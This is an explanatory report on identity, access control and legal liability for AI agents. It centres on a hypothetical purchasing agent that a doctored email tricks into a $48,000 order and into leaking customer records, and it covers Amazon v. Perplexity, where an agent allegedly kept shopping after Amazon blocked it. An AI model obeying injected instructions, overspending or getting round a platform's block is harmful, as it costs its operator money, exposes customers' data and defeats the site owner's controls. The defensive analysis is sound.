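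OAuth 2.0, a widely used authorization standard, provides the basic method. An early or careless setup might produce a token that just permits "purchasing". Fisher and Galluzzo point to an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which lets a company request much narrower permission, such as ordering packaging from three approved suppliers. They also recommend an extension that ties a token to a key the agent holds. An ordinary "bearer" token works for whoever has it, but with this extension a thief who copies the token also needs the agent's key.

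In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting such tokens from misuse. They appear to be the final version of a draft that Fisher and Galluzzo had recommended a few weeks earlier. The distributor now has finished NIST guidance on at least one part of the arrangement.

The distributor also moves the spending limit from the prompt to the payment system and sets the ordering system to hold each supplier order until the payment system approves the amount. The agent has no permission to open the customer database, because restocking a warehouse doesn't require it.

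The same email fools the agent again, and the agent tries to order $48,000 of stock. The payment system rejects the amount, the supplier never receives an order, and the manager gets an alert. The agent then tries to open the customer records and fails because its token doesn't cover them.

| | Borrowed login, limit only in the prompt | Own credential, limit in the payment system |
|---|---|---|
| The $48,000 order | Reaches the supplier | Stops before it reaches the supplier |
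| The 10,000 customer records | Go to the email's author | Stay in the database |
| What the logs contain | The manager's name, as if the manager had acted | The agent's identity, the manager who delegated the task, and both failed attempts |
| What the distributor must do to stop the agent | Change the manager's password | Cancel the agent's credential, while the manager keeps working |

The second version works without making the model better at spotting tricks. That is its main attraction because a company that buys an agent usually can't improve the model, but it can change its own payment and access settings.

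A payment limit has gaps, some of which a purchasing department could easily miss. If the payment system checks each order separately, the agent could place ten orders of $4,800 and spend the same $48,000, so the distributor also needs a cap on total daily or weekly spending. Many businesses also order on credit and pay the invoice later. A payment limit alone would then block the payment but not the order, and the distributor would have to argue with the supplier over who is legally bound by the order.

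The protection for customer records works only if the agent doesn't need them. An agent that arranges deliveries would need names and addresses, so an outsider might still trick it into sending some. The distributor could reduce that risk by letting the agent look up one customer at a time and email only approved recipients. An attacker could also stay under the limit with a useless $4,900 order, which would pass every check.

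The better log helps the distributor find out what happened, but it won't always help in a dispute. If the distributor had given the agent access to the customer database without a reason, the log would show that too. A log entry with the manager's name shows that the manager delegated a task, but doesn't prove that the manager approved a particular purchase. The distributor would still need to keep the original request and the doctored email to explain how the task led to the purchase.

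The Coalition for Secure AI's industry paper *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) gives a longer example of delegation, enforcement and logging for an invoice-processing agent.

### Control overlays for agents

NIST's work on control overlays could turn this sort of advice into something an auditor can check. The overlays start from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls, which range from passwords to locked server rooms. Few of these controls are specific to one technology, so an overlay lists the relevant ones, fills in details the catalogue leaves open, and explains how each control applies.

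Two existing controls show how this could work for the distributor. AC-6, on least privilege, already covers software processes that act on behalf of users, so it applies to an agent as written. AU-10, on non-repudiation, requires irrefutable evidence that a person, or a process acting for a person, performed certain actions, which each organisation defines for itself. An overlay for purchasing agents could define them as "every order and every transfer of customer data". It could also add a note under AC-6 that an instruction in a prompt doesn't count as an access restriction.

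NIST proposed a series of these overlays, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS), in August 2025. IDMWORKS notes that two of the five use cases concern agents, one for single-agent systems and one for systems in which several agents work together. The other three cover generative AI assistants, predictive AI and the developers of AI systems. NIST was still developing the overlays when IDMWORKS described the project, sometime after the concept paper's comment period closed in April.

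The distributor's purchasing agent would come under the single-agent overlay as long as it only calls ordinary software, such as the ordering system. If it hands parts of its work to other agents, the multi-agent overlay applies, and the company also has to control what passes between the agents. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor whether the product contains sub-agents, since it may look like a single agent from the outside.

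Overlays are likely to matter more in contracts than the blog posts. A customer can ask a supplier whether it has implemented AC-6 for its agents, and NIST already publishes procedures for assessing the controls in SP 800-53. A promise to follow a blog post is much harder to audit. The commenters who asked NIST for overlays in response to the January request probably had this in mind.

### The joint guidance from security agencies

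CISA, the NSA and foreign partner agencies also issued guidance on agents in 2026, and it agrees with the NIST posts on the main points. Companies should treat every agent as a distinct identity with narrow privileges, strong authentication and continuous verification, according to Enterprise Security Tech, a trade publication. The agencies describe compromised agents that approve payments, change contracts or take sensitive data while their actions still look legitimate in the audit logs.

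That last problem affects both versions of the distributor's agent. With the borrowed login, investigators reading the log would get the wrong idea of who acted. An agent with its own credential could still place that useless $4,900 order, and the log would accurately show an authorised agent making an authorised purchase. A separate identity makes an investigation easier, but nobody would have a reason to start one from that entry.

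The agencies concentrate on what an attacker could do with a badly governed agent, while Fisher and Galluzzo of NIST say more about which protocols a company could use and about the weaknesses of human approval. The agencies' joint guidance is also more definite. It tells companies to identify their agents, whereas the concept paper asks how they might do so. A customer drafting a supplier contract this year would get more usable wording from the joint guidance.

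Sources agree less on whether every agent needs a person behind it. Surace, a commentator quoted by Enterprise Security Tech, wants each agent to have a human owner who signs off on its access and risks, and Bradshaw wants a named sponsor. Fisher and Galluzzo would bind the agent's identity to "the user or system operating the agent", which allows for an agent started by another program. If the distributor's agent restocks the warehouse on a schedule at 2 a.m., nobody has delegated that particular task, and the log can show only the schedule and who set it up. Choosing a permanent owner for the agent is therefore worth the small effort.

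### Chains of agents and other unsettled questions

The second version of the distributor's system is fairly simple because one person delegates to one agent. Suppose instead that the purchasing agent asks another firm's sourcing agent to find cheaper cartons, and the sourcing agent passes the order to a third agent that deals with suppliers. The first two agents now have to pass on the manager's name and the $5,000 limit with the request. If the third agent uses its own credentials and has a limit of $50,000, the distributor's settings may have no effect on the order.

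WorkOS, which sells identity software, says NIST flags such chains as an open question. That goes further than the concept paper, in which Booth and colleagues ask only how to handle "on behalf of" delegation and don't mention agents that call other agents. Fisher and Galluzzo do discuss chains in the August post. They mention Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to pass authorization details from one agent to the next and narrow the permissions at each step. WorkOS is still right that the question is open in practice, because a company that depends on long chains will have few established methods to copy.

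An OAuth extension for exchanging tokens, published in 2020, shows part of the difficulty. Its tokens can include a history of everyone who has acted in the chain, but a system that receives one may base its access decision only on the original user and the current actor. An investigator can use the history afterwards, but the ordering system can't use it to reject a request because an agent two steps back was untrustworthy.

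Chains also make it harder to withdraw permission. Some tokens contain everything a system needs to check them, so the system never contacts the issuer. This is fast, but the token normally keeps working until it expires, even if the distributor cancels the agent's account. Short expiry times reduce the danger, but in a chain that crosses several companies, the distributor may not know which tokens exist or how long they last.

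*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper by South and several co-authors, describes example uses that include repeated delegation between agents, as well as agents that act for several people at once. The second case could easily arise at the distributor. If the warehouse supervisor and the purchasing manager share an agent, it may combine information that only one of them has permission to see. Booth and colleagues also asked how a company decides whether a user may see the combined result when an agent gathers data from several sources.

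The OpenID Foundation (2026) told NIST that people and agents expect fine-grained answers from identity systems that are still maturing. A standard may therefore be published well before the products a distributor can buy support it. Fisher and Galluzzo are more optimistic about the basics, saying that companies can already issue narrow, short-lived tokens. They can both be right, because one agent with one token is much easier to handle than a chain across three firms.

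A reader commenting on the August post raised a more basic objection, that every identity in a process can be known and every authorization valid while the agent still drifts from what its user originally allowed. The agent may switch tools or find another route to the same goal, and asking a person to approve each change would bring back the fatigue that Fisher and Galluzzo warn about. Access controls restrict which actions are possible, but the distributor can't use them to determine whether a permitted purchase of 400 cartons was what the manager meant.

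Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase of the planned demonstration, although they may address public-facing agents later. If an unknown firm's sales agent contacts the distributor with an offer, the first phase won't help the distributor work out who sent the agent or whether it has authority to sell anything.

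## Responsibility for what an agent does

Loring and Lee ask who is legally responsible when a company's agent accepts a contract, starts a wire transfer or shares confidential information. They suggest it could be the user who delegated the task, the company that deployed the agent, or the vendor that built the model. Under American law, the answer depends on the event, because different rules apply to each.

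After the $48,000 order and the leak of customer records, the distributor could face three disputes, and it might win one and lose another:

| Question | Who would raise it | Main law |
|---|---|---|
| Must the distributor honour the order? | The supplier | Contract law and the statutes on electronic transactions |
| Must it pay for the harm from the leak? | The customers | Negligence and other tort law |
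| Was its agent allowed on another company's system? | The owner of that system | Anti-hacking statutes and terms of use |

A separate credential and a good log are useful evidence in all three, but don't decide any of them. The distributor and the supplier could agree that the log is accurate and still disagree about who has to pay for the stock.

### Contracts that software makes

Two statutes cover most American contracts that software makes. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without a person's review. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 has nearly the same definition. A purchasing agent built on a language model meets both definitions.

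Under UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or read the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, such as a clerk in the supplier's sales office. The parties must have agreed to deal electronically, but a court can infer this from their behaviour, and companies that have exchanged orders by email for years would struggle to deny it. The distributor therefore can't avoid the order just because no employee saw it.

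The supplier still has to show that the order is attributable to the distributor. Under E-SIGN, a court may not reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the party the contract would bind. Congress didn't specify when an agent's action is attributable to a party. Under UETA, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the supplier may prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure worked. If the order came with a key that only the distributor's agent holds, the supplier has strong evidence that the order came from that agent.

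UETA was written mostly with simpler software in mind, but its official comments also consider artificial intelligence. They say that programs might one day act autonomously, not just automatically, and that courts could then interpret the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. UETA therefore probably covers today's agents, but it has no specific rule for a program that a stranger can talk into buying something.

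### Why software is not an agent in the older legal sense

In the law of agency, an agent is a person or company that agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. For example, a buyer employed by a wholesaler owes the wholesaler loyalty and may have to pay damages for breaking that duty. A program can't agree to anything in this sense, and it has no money to pay damages.

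The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, concluded in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) that a computer program can't be a principal or an agent, and that programs are instruments of the people who use them, even if a program malfunctions in a way nobody anticipated. On that view, the $48,000 order is the distributor's own. Courts often follow the institute's summaries of the law.

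This is hard on deployers, because an employer can at least argue that a human buyer exceeded their authority. The distributor would probably ask the court to treat its software like an employee for this purpose, and the supplier would use the same analogy against the distributor.

An employee has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the employer wants, based on what the employer has told them. The distributor told its agent to spend no more than $5,000, so a human buyer with the same instruction would have had no actual authority to place the larger order. The comparison is imperfect because a court would have to decide what a language model "reasonably believes" after reading an email that contradicts its instructions. A judge could avoid that problem by looking only at what the distributor wrote.

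Apparent authority exists when the supplier reasonably believes, because of something the employer said or did, that the buyer may place the order. A company that makes someone its purchasing manager generally can't enforce a private spending limit against a supplier who didn't know about it. The supplier here would rely on the purchasing mailbox and ordering-system account that the distributor gave its agent, and on any earlier agent orders that the distributor paid for. The agent's own assurance that it could spend $48,000 wouldn't be enough, because the supplier's belief must come from the distributor's conduct.

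### The contract question in the distributor example

The distributor would probably have to honour the order. The supplier received an ordinary purchase order through the usual channel and never saw the prompt that contained the limit, so it has a good argument whether the court treats the agent as a tool or compares it to an employee.

American courts took a similar approach long before language models. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), an insurer's computer had reinstated a lapsed car policy after the driver's fatal accident. The insurer called this a computer error, but a federal appeals court held the company responsible for what its computer did and held it to the policy. The distributor could try to distinguish the case because that computer followed rules that people had written for it. However, the supplier had no more control over the distributor's software than Bockhorst had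 over State Farm's.

The distributor's best argument is that the order was the act of the outsider who wrote the email. When a thief orders goods with a company's stolen password, the company can argue that it never placed the order. But the distributor's own agent placed this one, using access the distributor had given it. That looks more like a swindler deceiving an employee into buying something. A company deceived that way can sometimes cancel the order, but usually not if an innocent seller has already relied on it, for example by shipping the goods. Courts have little precedent for choosing between these comparisons when the outsider tricked a language model rather than a person.

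The distributor could also argue that the order was a mistake, and it would have a better chance if the supplier had reason to notice the mistake. If the distributor had never ordered more than $4,000 of stock at a time, an experienced clerk might be expected to call before filling an order twelve times as large. The clerk would have no reason to call if the distributor's orders often reached $50,000.

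The supplier may use software to accept orders, in which case nobody there would have looked at the amount. Singapore's highest court dealt with that problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), where trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrencies at about 250 times the market rate after a fault on Quoine's platform. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void for mistake. The court looked mainly at what the programmer of B2C2's software had known, and it held that Quoine had no right to cancel the trades. American courts don't have to follow this decision, and the court's approach is harder to apply to a language model because no programmer chose the terms of the particular deal.

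UETA's separate rule on errors wouldn't help the distributor. It lets an individual undo some errors they make while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10 in an online shop that offers no chance to correct the order. The distributor is a company, and its own software made the error.

Acting quickly could save the distributor more money than any of these arguments. A purchase order is often only an offer, which the buyer can withdraw until the seller accepts it by confirming or shipping. Even after acceptance, a buyer that refuses the goods doesn't automatically owe the full price. A supplier that can resell ordinary stock would usually claim only its resale loss and extra costs, which may come to far less than $48,000. But if the distributor accepts the goods and sells them to its own customers, it will owe the price and can hardly claim it never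 wanted the order.

The agent's separate credential might change the result, but only if the supplier can see its limits. If the agent sends each order with a signed statement that it may spend up to $5,000, the supplier would have trouble claiming that it reasonably believed the agent was authorized to place a $48,000 order. A limit that exists only inside the distributor's payment system may prevent the loss, but if an order gets through anyway, the supplier will not have seen the limit.

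### Harm and California's AB 316

The customers whose records leaked have no contract dispute with the supplier. They would sue the distributor for the harm, most likely for negligence, and the distributor might want to blame the agent. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), known as AB 316, bars one version of that argument. It became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 under the state's usual rule for bills that set no other date, which GovBuddy's *AB 316* describes.

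The act's operative text, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This could apply to the distributor, its software vendor and the laboratory behind the model.

AB 316 doesn't make any of them automatically liable. The customers must still prove their case, and defendants can still present other defences, including evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of others. The distributor could say that the outsider committed a crime, or that the vendor sold a product that followed instructions in strangers' emails. The vendor could reply that it had warned the distributor not to give the agent access to customer records. The agent's logs could matter a lot because they show whose settings let the records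 out.

Lawyers may disagree about how far the act's ban on the autonomy defence extends. A defendant clearly cannot argue that "the agent did it, not us". The act does allow evidence that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, but that evidence may rest on exactly the same facts, and a plaintiff would call it the autonomy defence under another name. In the distributor's case, a claim that the attack was unforeseeable would be weak anyway, since NIST described this kind of attack in its January notice.

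The law firm Baker Botts thinks AB 316 only makes explicit what courts would probably have decided without it. It cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case in which the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument, found that the airline had negligently misinformed the customer, and awarded him about C$650 in damages plus interest and fees. The decision does not bind American courts and concerned a chatbot that only gave information, but an American company would probably have just as much trouble winning with the same argument.

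In *Mobley v. Workday*, also from 2024, a job applicant sued a software vendor, claiming that its screening tools discriminated against him when he applied to various employers. A federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent under discrimination law. The alleged agent was the company, not its software, so the ruling fits the older definition of an agency relationship. It came early in the case and did not decide whether anyone had discriminated. The ruling suggests that a vendor that takes over part of a deployer's decision-making may also be responsible for those decisions, although that doesn't release the deployer.

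### Amazon's complaint against Perplexity

The best-known lawsuit over AI agents so far concerns the third question, whether an agent may enter someone else's system. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon for a customer logged in to their own account.

In *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter of 31 October, Amazon's lawyer wrote that in 2024, before Comet, Perplexity had bought goods for customers through its own Amazon accounts and had agreed to stop. Amazon noticed Comet's agent in its store in August 2025 and asked Perplexity to identify it. According to the letter, Perplexity refused, so Amazon blocked the agent, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the agent identified itself after the block.

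Amazon sued Perplexity in early November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. Its complaint compared Perplexity to an intruder who uses "code rather than a lockpick" (quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act*, 2025). Under the CFAA provision central to the case, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization and obtained information from it, and that this cost Amazon at least $5,000 within a year.

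The dispute about identification concerns the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to every website it visits to indicate what software is requesting the page. Amazon alleged that Comet sent Chrome's string, so the agent looked like a human customer using Google's browser. Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves.

Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*, a technical blog post, explains that smaller browsers such as Vivaldi and Brave often use Chrome's user-agent string because many websites turn off features for browsers they don't recognise. Even Chrome's own string contains the names of older browsers. A judge therefore couldn't infer much from a copied string alone, though Amazon had a stronger point if Perplexity changed Comet to defeat a specific block.

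Loring and Lee write that Perplexity's agent "violated 'User-Agent' identification headers while scraping Amazon's systems". They are right that identification was central, but the rest of the description is inaccurate. A header is something a browser sends, so it can't be violated; Amazon relied on a duty in its conditions of use. "Scraping" usually means copying large amounts of data from a website, whereas the main allegations in the complaint concern an agent that entered customers' private accounts and shopped there at their request.

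That difference strengthens Perplexity's reply, because Perplexity could say that Amazon's customers had asked it to act for them. A company that copies a website for its own purposes can't easily say that. In a post that Customer Experience Dive reported, Perplexity accused Amazon of opposing "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant or an employee". It argued that because customers may shop on Amazon, they may also have help doing so.

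### The injunction and the appeal

In March 2026 the district court called the case close but sided with Amazon. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. She barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and from creating or using Amazon accounts for that purpose, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). In that case the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held a company liable for continuing to use Facebook through consenting users' accounts after Facebook told it to stop.

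The Ninth Circuit paused the injunction during the appeal and vacated it on 4 August. The full opinion is on FindLaw as *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.* Judge Milan Smith found that Perplexity probably hadn't accessed Amazon's computers, so he didn't decide whether a customer's permission can override Amazon's refusal.

Smith's reasoning depends on how Comet works. When a customer asks the Assistant to find a product, it sends screenshots of the page in the customer's browser to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions, and the browser carries them out. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The CFAA punishes "whoever" gains unauthorized access, and "whoever" means a person or company. The Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool, and Smith concluded that the customer was the one using it to enter Amazon's store. He added that courts should read an ambiguous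 criminal statute narrowly, and that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary customers to prosecution. The California claim failed for the same reason.

At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer tried to show that Perplexity was in control by pointing out that the shopping stops if someone cuts the connection to Perplexity's servers. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could put a smaller model on the customer's own computer. The agent would then work without that connection, and Amazon would presumably still object. The same post also undermines the court's test. A request from the user's machine doesn't prove that the user directed it, because a vendor can update a browser remotely and could even make it visit websites that the user never asked for.

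Smith left open whether Perplexity might, on different facts, control the Assistant enough to gain access through it. He also wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". The opinion doesn't cover tort claims, and in a footnote Smith said Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

The Software & Information Industry Association supported Amazon's request for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when the operator of an agent is responsible for it, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case then went back to the district court. Amazon lost its injunction but could still win the lawsuit,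 because the appeals court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the existing evidence.

### What the ruling means for a company that uses an agent

Much of the law-firm commentary treats the decision as good news for AI developers, but it may be less welcome to their customers. If the user is the one who accesses a website, a company that sends its agent there can't assume that the vendor will be held responsible. Law professor Eric Goldman, in comments added to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), asked whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users.

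Suppose the distributor's agent orders through a supplier's website whose terms ban automated buying. If the agent works through a browser on the distributor's computer, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning suggests that the distributor accessed the site. If the agent connects from the vendor's servers, the vendor may be the party that accessed it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes the second design as riskier for developers. A purchasing manager probably won't know which design the company bought, but can ask the vendor.

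A business that defeats a claim under the anti-hacking laws may still face other claims from the website's owner. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) lists breach of contract, interference with property and unfair competition among them, and gives the example of hiQ, which collected public profiles from LinkedIn. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA. Later that year the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ. If a supplier's website has similar terms and the distributor accepted them when it opened its account, the supplier could object to the agent under those terms without relying on the CFAA.

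### What an identification standard would have settled

Loring and Lee present the lawsuit as an example of the covert activity that NIST's identity standards aim to prevent. An agreed standard would have helped with part of the dispute. If browsers had had a common way to announce that an agent was acting, which company made it and which customer had sent it, there would have been much less to argue about over Chrome's string. Amazon could have checked whether Comet followed the standard, and Perplexity couldn't have defended the Chrome string as normal browser practice. Records in a standard format might also have shown what changed after the August block.

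The companies also disagreed about whether Perplexity's agent could use Amazon's store at all. Before Comet's release, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed there. An honest label would have let Amazon enforce that decision, so Perplexity had a commercial reason not to use one. Amazon also launched its own shopping agents in 2025. A technical standard can help Amazon identify a competitor's agent, but it can't determine whether Amazon must give that agent access because a customer sent it.

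An identification standard wouldn't have settled who "accesses" a website under the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit decided that from the route the data took and the meaning of the statute, and the data would have taken the same route if Comet had identified itself accurately. A voluntary standard also wouldn't have required Perplexity to identify its agent. Amazon's conditions of use already required that, and the problem was enforcing them.

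The first phase of NIST's planned demonstration won't cover this situation. If NIST or an industry body produces a standard for agents that arrive from outside, website owners could make compliance a condition of entry. The distributor could then give its vendor a specific requirement, and a supplier could more easily prove that the distributor had broken the terms.

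## Reasonable care in negligence cases

If the distributor's customers sue in California, AB 316 stops the distributor from blaming its agent. The customers still have to prove, normally through a negligence claim, that the distributor itself was careless. NIST's publications could help them show what a careful company would have done.

### What the customers have to prove

A negligence claim has four elements. The distributor must have owed the customers reasonable care (duty) and failed to take it (breach). That failure must have caused the customers harm (causation), and the harm must be a loss that the law recognises (damage).

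The customers would argue that the distributor took on a duty when it collected their details, and breached it by giving a purchasing agent access to a customer database it did not need. Causation looks fairly simple, since the agent could not have sent the records without that access. Damage is harder to establish because it depends on what the records contained.

The lawsuits over Change Healthcare, a company that processes medical claims, show why it matters which data is stolen. In February 2024, hackers stole data on more than 190 million patients from the company. *In re* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the District of Minnesota on the patients' lawsuit, found that the patients had enough of an injury to sue in federal court. The stolen data included Social Security numbers and medical records, which criminals can use for identity theft. The judge contrasted this with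 an earlier case in which thieves took only card details from a grocery chain, and the appeals court saw no substantial risk of future identity theft. The distributor's customers would have a weak case if the agent sent only business addresses and order histories, and a much stronger one if it sent bank details or tax numbers.

### Voluntary guidance and broken laws

Most jurors don't know how a company should set up an AI purchasing agent, so the customers would probably hire an expert to explain it. The expert needs to compare the distributor's setup with something more than personal opinion, such as NIST's guidance.

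Expert Institute's *Court Examines Whether Cyber Security Expert May Rely on Self-Defined Industry Standard* describes a case in which an expert measured a defendant's security against criteria from NIST, the payment card industry and another security body. The court accepted this as a valid way to establish an industry standard for handling confidential client information. In an earlier case, *Kaufman v. Pfizer*, a court had excluded an expert who offered no meaningful industry standard beyond her own experience. The later ruling concerned the expert's method and did not decide whether the defendant had been careless.

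Under the doctrine of negligence per se, many courts treat a company's violation of a statute or regulation as a breach in itself if the rule exists to prevent a particular kind of harm. The company usually can't argue that the rule was unnecessary or that its own approach was just as good. It can make both arguments against a NIST guideline, and the jury may decide how much weight to give the guideline.

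Plaintiffs often bring both claims, as the Change Healthcare patients did in separate counts. *Data Breach Class Action Review* (2025) describes another lawsuit in which the court dismissed the negligence per se claim but let the ordinary negligence claim proceed to discovery, where the parties exchange evidence. The distributor's customers would probably rely on ordinary negligence too, unless they can find a law that required the distributor to restrict its agent's access.

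### Why industry custom is not a complete defence

The distributor might answer that many other companies also run agents on borrowed logins. The leading case on that argument is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), about two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928. A gale sank one barge from each tow. The government had broadcast weather warnings by radio, and four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The two tugs missed the warnings because their masters' personal radios didn't work.

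The tugs' owner pointed out that most tug companies did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand replied that common practice is usually reasonable, but "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind new devices. Courts decide what the law requires, he wrote, and some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission". A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it would have protected the barges from a danger the masters could not otherwise learn about. The court held the tugs responsible.

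In The T.J. Hooper, Hand found that there was no custom about radios, though people often cite the case as if he had overruled a settled one. One company supplied radios and the rest left it to their crews. He wrote that in that situation a court may say that those who thought a device necessary were right. The case also concerned whether the tugs were seaworthy under maritime law, though courts have since applied Hand's reasoning to ordinary negligence.

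Plaintiffs therefore don't have to wait for companies to adopt NIST's standards widely before citing them, as Loring and Lee forecast they will. If a few careful distributors already build spending and access limits into their systems, the customers can point to those distributors.

Hand's reasoning also limits what a company gains by following published guidance. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois and nearby states, repeated in 2013 that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive as to negligence liability". A distributor that follows every NIST document has good evidence of care, but a jury can still find that it should have done more, and only a statute can give it firmer protection.

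### What *Dittman v. UPMC* decided

*NIST's Agent Standards Are Voluntary* (Nair, 2026), a machine-written article on the news site Forkast, cites the Pennsylvania Supreme Court's *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) as authority for using NIST's standards in negligence suits. The article credits the court with saying that usual practice is not the final word on what ought to be done, but is critical evidence of the expected care. The majority opinion does not contain this remark, discuss custom as evidence, or mention NIST. The remark resembles one by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes in *Texas & Pacific Railway v. Behymer* (1903), which Hand cited in the tug case.

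*Dittman* is about duty. Criminals had stolen the personal and financial details of all 62,000 current and former employees of UPMC, a Pittsburgh medical group, and used some of this data to file false tax returns. The employees alleged that UPMC fell short of "current data security industry standards" on encryption, firewalls and authentication. The trial judge dismissed their claim, reasoning in part that no generally accepted standards of care existed for protecting data and that expert witnesses and juries were a poor way to develop them.

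The Pennsylvania Supreme Court reversed that result, holding that an employer that collects employees' sensitive data and stores it on a system connected to the internet must take reasonable care to protect the data. Because the case was at an early stage, the court assumed that the employees' allegations were true and did not decide whether UPMC had been careless.

The case is therefore only indirectly relevant to NIST's work. Once a company has a duty of reasonable care, a court needs a way to judge what that care involves, and published standards can help fill the gap that worried the trial judge.

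Ropes & Gray (2019) called *Dittman* the first decision by a state supreme court to formally recognise this duty. Fenwick's *Pennsylvania High Court’s Dittman Ruling* notes that the decision concerned employee data under Pennsylvania law. The distributor holds customer records, but judges have since stated the duty more broadly. In a lawsuit over a ransomware attack on a Philadelphia casino, a judge cited *Dittman* for a duty on any entity that collects and stores sensitive personal information, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026). Georgia's Court of Appeals also found that the plaintiffs in *Bland* had adequately pleaded a duty, according to CLM, an organisation for insurance-claims professionals.

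### Published guidance in data-breach lawsuits

Most of these rulings are on motions to dismiss, in which a defendant asks the judge to end the case before anyone has tested the evidence. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. A plaintiff who survives the motion has not proved that the company ignored a standard, or that a reasonable company would have followed it.

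One of the Change Healthcare patients' allegations is close to the distributor's situation. They said the company gave employees more access than their jobs required, contrary to federal law and industry standards, and that this let hackers use a low-level employee's stolen login to create administrator accounts. The patients also cited federal agencies' recommendations on encryption, although the judge's account of these allegations doesn't name NIST. The judge found that they had alleged enough about injury and causation for that stage of the case.

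A lawsuit against the internet security company Cloudflare shows how a court may treat a departure from industry practice. The cryptocurrency lender Celsius lost more than $50 million that it had stored on BadgerDAO, a platform that used Cloudflare's services. According to the complaint, Cloudflare issued access keys before it had properly verified accounts. A hacker obtained one in September 2021, stayed undetected for two months and then began transferring funds. Judge Martin Glenn of the US Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York held in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order Denying Cloudflare Motion to Dismiss* that the alleged departure from industry practice and ordinary prudence was enough to plead a breach. Celsius still has to prove that the practice existed and that Cloudflare departed from it.

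A few cases get further. In the lawsuit over a data breach at the fast-food chain Sonic, the defendants asked for summary judgment, which ends a case if the plaintiffs' evidence could not persuade a reasonable jury. The judge rejected their arguments that they had no duty to prevent the breach and had not caused the loss, and left the negligence claim for trial. The text of the case is on the legal database Midpage.

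None of these courts relied on NIST's work on agents, and several ruled before it existed. A trial judge may have relied on it by early December 2026 without publicity, since many orders receive none. According to the headline of Nair's July article, plaintiffs' lawyers already treat the standards as binding, but the article doesn't identify any cases.

### The cost of a precaution

Hand later turned his point about cheap radios into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), he wrote that a precaution is required if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Judges use the formula more to guide their reasoning than to calculate, and they usually instruct juries only on reasonable care. It still helps explain why the same control might be required of one company and not another.

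Suppose a leak of the distributor's 10,000 customer records would cause $1 million of harm, or $100 per record. For $20,000 a year, the distributor could buy a control that checks every record the agent requests and blocks messages to unapproved addresses. The result depends on how much the control reduces the risk:

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of a leak without it | Chance with it | Expected loss avoided each year |
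|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking control, agent reads email from anyone | $20,000 | 4% | 1% | $30,000 |
| Checking control, agent reads email from known suppliers | $20,000 | 2% | 1% | $10,000 |
| Removing the agent's access to the database | $500 | 2% | 0.5% | $15,000 |

In the first row, the distributor looks careless if it doesn't buy the control, because it would save $20,000 but add $30,000 in expected harm. In the second row, leaving the control out looks reasonable, because it costs $20,000 and prevents only $10,000 in expected harm. The control breaks even if it reduces the chance of a leak by two percentage points. The size of the loss matters just as much. If the records contained bank details and a leak would cause $2.5 million of harm, the control in the second row would prevent $25,000 in expected harm a year and be worth buying.

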